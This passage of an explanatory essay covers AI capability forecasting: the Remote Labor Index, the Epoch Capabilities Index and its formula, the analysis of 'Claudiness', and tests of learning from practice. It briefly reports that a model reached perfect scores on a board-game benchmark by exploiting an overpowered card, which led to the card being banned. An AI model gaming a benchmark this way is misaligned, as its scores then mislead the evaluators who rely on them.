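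The scoring also helps explain how models went from "not close" to 41% so quickly. A project counts only if the whole result is acceptable. As with FrontierMath problems that take many steps, the score can stay near zero for a long time while models steadily improve on the details, then rise sharply. For someone willing to fix a few mistakes by hand, the early models may have been more useful than their scores suggested, and the later jump in usefulness may have been smaller than the jump in scores.

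On Burnham's reading, the new score implies that Fable 5.2 should produce acceptable work about two times in five when a client has a clear brief for a self-contained project of this kind. The client still has to check whether each piece of work is acceptable. The score doesn't mean that AI can replace 41% of freelancers, because freelancers also find clients, work out what they want and adapt when they change their minds. But Brand and Burnham expected progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, so on their view AI should now be considerably more helpful with design and video work than it was a year ago. Burnham's remark in May was about the models available then, and a forecaster who took it to mean that success was years away would have been badly wrong.

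Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work suggest that the difference between tasks and jobs still matters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six models by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The 11 tasks, which included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, required models to gather context and use tools. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and an employer may judge its own work more strictly than an outsider would. Still, the model that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index did not yet do the work well enough for Epoch to accept it from an employee.

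### What Burnham would watch next

The first question on Burnham's August 2026 list, published by Epoch AI, is whether AI can do his job, which would mean moving from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended work. In Epoch's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. If that changes, Burnham expects more disruption to jobs and continued fast growth in AI companies' revenue.

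Burnham's favourite test of open-ended work is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Because the café is a real business, nobody has to argue about whether the test resembles real work. But a café can fail because of its location or its prices, and one café gives little basis for comparing models. Burnham expects repeated case studies to address some of these problems. On the podcast, he suggested giving AI a task it obviously can't do and trying again about every four months. Researchers would then have a baseline and a well-practised method when the next jump in ability came. He thinks these jumps happen roughly every 18 months.

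The second question is whether AI is improving in areas where it could soon have a large economic effect. Burnham considers cybersecurity the most obvious one now. Another is computer use, because many people use AI only through chat apps. He guesses that fast, reliable computer use would greatly increase adoption, though he doesn't know how fast or reliable it would have to be.

Accuracy scores alone can't show whether agents are useful in practice. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, found that agents of the time could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. Agents also still struggle with longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the original OSWorld test, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The best agent on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* completes 44% of them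 in full.

Burnham would also track whether AI can help with physical repairs, such as by guiding a less-skilled technician through fixing a broken machine on a factory floor. In August he thought AI could not yet do this. A month later, Burnham and Aiden Ament reported that the best score on Epoch's furniture-assembly test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Aiden Ament* page. That test uses 60 photographs from three pieces of IKEA furniture, for which clear instructions exist. A technician with a broken machine may not know which part has failed, so a direct test of repair help would have to include finding the fault and measure whether the machine works afterwards.

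## What can a forecaster infer when all the benchmarks rise together?

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model outperformed its rivals. Such tables are now routine. The benchmarks are supposed to measure different things, yet new models tend to improve on many of them at once. A forecaster who knew why could better predict whether the next model will also improve at tasks that no benchmark covers.

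### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's single capability score for each model, fitted to results on many benchmarks. Any one benchmark can only separate models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. The index gets around this by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

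score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models become more capable. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The values in this example are invented:

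| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 2, slope 3) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 3, slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.0 | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 2.5 | 82% | 27% |
| New | 3.0 | Not tested | 50% |

For Middle on the easy benchmark, 3 × (2.5 − 2) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 82%. Old and New have no benchmark in common, but Middle's scores connect them. Someone who knew the slopes could work backwards from 82% and 27% to find that Middle's capability is half a unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and half a unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore one unit harder than the easy one, and New is one unit more capable than Old.

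In reality nobody knows the slopes either, so a computer looks for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the published scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation on average, which is a lot for a method that describes each model with one number.

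Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two.

### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number doesn't capture. This method combines many measurements into a few weighted sums, called components, that account for as much of the variation as possible. For people's height, arm length and shoe size, the first component would be roughly overall size, because all three go up together. The second would describe differences unrelated to the first, such as having long arms for one's size.

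Burnham used the data behind the ECI, but only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to general capability. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, the weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

Burnham compared the sizes of the other components with those from random data of the same shape to see which were real. Only the second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests of agents, such as OSWorld and a benchmark set in the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on FrontierMath Tier 4 and two tests of visual understanding. Burnham couldn't quite make sense of this until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models with the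 highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which is consistent with the component being unrelated to overall capability.

Many models had never taken many of the benchmarks, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Judging from the method alone, this could have affected the result in two ways. Averaging similar models smooths out a model's peculiarities, which would make the first component look larger. And if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the method would copy family traits into the gaps and exaggerate the second component. Burnham published the data and code, so someone could check by hiding known scores and seeing how accurately the method restores them.

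The Claude pattern probably isn't just a product of the filled-in scores, because a similar pattern appears with the ECI, which uses only actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models' scores on GeoBench, which involves images.

### Deep or contingent?

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the work that improves one doesn't improve the others. Developers improve them all anyway because customers want models that can do many things.

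The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing program, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. But early large language models, which learned to predict text from the web, beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a company improves a general ability or many separate skills. Suppose one company finds a way to increase a general reasoning ability, while another hires chemists to write chemistry problems, programmers to write coding problems, and so on for twenty subjects. With each release, both companies' scores rise on all twenty benchmarks. A principal component analysis would find one large component in either case, because it uses only the scores, not how the companies raised them.

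The second component helps a little because it suggests a case where a developer worked on some abilities more than others. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were excellent at that but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined all the scores, Claude should have become exceptional at mathematics too. Epoch AI published this as only "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Burnham's caution seems right, because the component barely stands out from noise and would also appear in a mixed world, where scores depend mostly on general ability and partly on specialised training.

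Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence. Much of this data is for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. But the spending isn't decisive evidence, because the training might also make models better at other tasks.

In the deep world, a forecaster can expect improvement on tasks that nobody has tested or trained for. In the contingent world, a forecaster can expect little improvement of this kind, and in Burnham's words every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for". He doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can add to the training distribution. So he would expect broad progress to continue in the contingent world too, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for it. A forecaster who believes in that world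 should follow AI companies' finances as closely as their benchmark scores.

### Why outsiders can't easily tell

Testing models on something developers haven't trained them to do could separate the two worlds, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can mistake contamination for generalization. Benchmaxxing can also mislead them, because a developer that tunes its models for all the famous benchmarks will raise those scores together. This looks like a general ability even if the models improve at little else.

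This also matters for comparisons between companies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the ECI. In his August 2026 list of questions for Epoch AI, Burnham asks whether such gaps are consistent across domains. Developers of open models have less money and may concentrate on a few central areas, such as coding, while neglecting many others that customers value. If so, the true gap is larger than the gap on the ECI. That would help the leading companies earn enough to sustain their spending on infrastructure, on which progress depends in the contingent world.

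In 2025 Burnham proposed finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. He saw two difficulties. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what counts as unusual for a model, and benchmarks on which top models do badly tend to get more attention, so a search for unusual tests may turn up too many that models do badly on.

### Later evidence

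Epoch AI has since built something close to this test, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), which consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program played random games to the middle and kept positions with a single best next move. The model has to find that move from a text description. Epoch keeps the game, the prompt and the positions secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

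Burnham concludes from models' improvement at these puzzles that models aren't bad at everything far from their training distribution, at least in the strongest sense. But the game is well known, so the training data presumably includes text about it, and training on similar games may have helped. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how unusual the puzzles are.

Burnham's other example is that models do nearly as well on MirrorCode, Epoch's program-rebuilding benchmark, when they write in programming languages with little training data. A developer therefore doesn't have to invest in each language separately. This is good evidence against an extreme version of the contingent world, but it shows transfer only within programming.

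The evidence on Claude's profile is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares versions of the index, each built from benchmarks in a single field. Claude's advantage in software engineering had lasted through most generations, but the mathematics gap seemed to be closing. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores, which is less than the uncertainty in those scores. Anthropic may have paid for more mathematics training, which would fit the contingent explanation, or general improvement may have raised the mathematics scores too.

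### Learning a board game

A model that could learn an unfamiliar task by practising it would depend less on its training distribution. It would also be harder to test for safety, because it could acquire dangerous abilities after release. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test of this ability, EBR-bench, which uses the fairly obscure game Earthborne Rangers. Players explore a wilderness and try to complete up to 21 objectives.

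Models got the rules, a card database and a map, and played the game 10 or 30 times. They could take notes between games, and only the last fifth of the games counted. Scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives an expert achieved.

Much of the problem was a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck runs out. Experts lose about 0.6 cards a round this way and get around 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds a day. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although they had plenty of practice games. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by their training distributions.

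That conclusion soon needed revising. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI. The best human player in Epoch's study had used the same card. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the benchmark was meant to test.

A high score doesn't show that a model has learned from practice, so Epoch also measured how much better models do with ten games than with two. In July the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The smaller gains are less certain, because changing how often a model has to summarise its earlier work can also move its score by one to three objectives. According to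 an outside audit that Epoch commissioned, the setup probably understates what models can learn. These results are decent evidence that models have begun to learn from practice, but they don't show whether developers trained them specifically to take better notes.

### Where Burnham stood by August 2026

In the 2025 study, Burnham leaned slightly towards the contingent explanation, that companies are working hard on every domain separately. In the August list, he treats the question as open and gives equal space to an underlying factor "akin to IQ in humans". That factor might be the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently.

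He now describes models' reasoning as "already quite flexible" and thinks it entirely possible that reinforcement learning has crossed a threshold beyond which models get better at everything at once. He is less sure about tasks far from the training distribution, especially those with results that are hard to check. The puzzle and MirrorCode results seem to justify this change of view, although neither covers the hard-to-check tasks that make up much of ordinary work.

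### Extrapolating the trend

A forecaster can extrapolate the trend without settling this question. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is about 13 ECI points a year when converted using the two anchor models. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate implies a score of about 161 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5 in data from Epoch AI, with a margin of about three points either way. So the simple projection did well over ten months, at least as a forecast of the index itself.

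The line's slope has changed. According to the same data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Burnham considers the ECI very useful for detecting this sort of acceleration, which could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

However, this kind of detection is not very reliable. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data, and it usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated progress was steady. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

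### Do the units mean anything?

A more basic objection is that the index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that absolute values are meaningless, but says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That claim depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, under which going from 50% to 73% on a given benchmark takes the same increase in capability as going from 73% to 88%. A different curve could rank the models in nearly the same order but space them differently.

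Claims about the speed of progress depend on the spacing between scores. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year is about a sevenfold increase in time horizon. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential growth in time horizon, and neither is obviously the right measure of capability.

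This objection weakens claims of acceleration but doesn't defeat them. A smooth change of units can turn a straight line into a curve, but it wouldn't normally produce a sudden break like the one in 2024. A change in the mix of benchmarks could produce such a break if designers responded to reasoning models by making more tests of mathematics and coding, because the index would then give more weight to what those models do best.

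Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this worry. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. A forecaster should therefore be fairly confident that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, and much less confident that it sped up everywhere. This is roughly the pattern to expect in the contingent world.

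The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival evaluation method, objects to finding abilities by analysing a population of models. An ability that nearly every model has, or nearly every model lacks, causes no differences between them, so the analysis can't find it. The team also says that the apparent structure changes as models change, and points out that one study in 2023 found three underlying factors, another found one, and Burnham found two. It adds that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

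The ADeLe method instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a question demands. It then predicts whether a model will answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from unfamiliar tasks, the method gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The published tests stop at models from the o1 generation, so it is unclear how well the method works on current models.

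The instability is a good reason not to treat "Claudiness" as a permanent feature of AI, and the apparent narrowing of Claude's mathematics gap is another. The instability is a weaker reason to doubt the ECI as a rough ranking. Burnham acknowledges that the index's link to real-world impact is unclear. He would like to connect it to an economic measure, such as the revenue an extra point brings, which would make an acceleration easier to interpret.

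### What could change the slope

Burnham's list includes two questions whose answers could make any trend line wrong. The first is how much models gain from thinking for longer. Experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, meaning that each equal improvement requires multiplying the computation. If ten times the computation adds five percentage points to a score, the next five points require a hundred times the original amount. Because costs fall, an ability that is impractically expensive today may soon be affordable. Burnham also notes that nobody knows the best way to use the computation, since teams of agents might do better than one long chain of reasoning. Gains may also continue for longer in fields where a model can easily check its progress.

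The second is whether AI can do AI research, which could lead to runaway growth in capabilities. Burnham would like a broad set of benchmarks covering different parts of the research process, so that forecasters get a warning before the effect appears in the ECI. This is difficult because the most important research happens inside companies that outsiders can't observe well, and because realistic experiments require so many expensive chips that running them as a benchmark is sometimes impractical.
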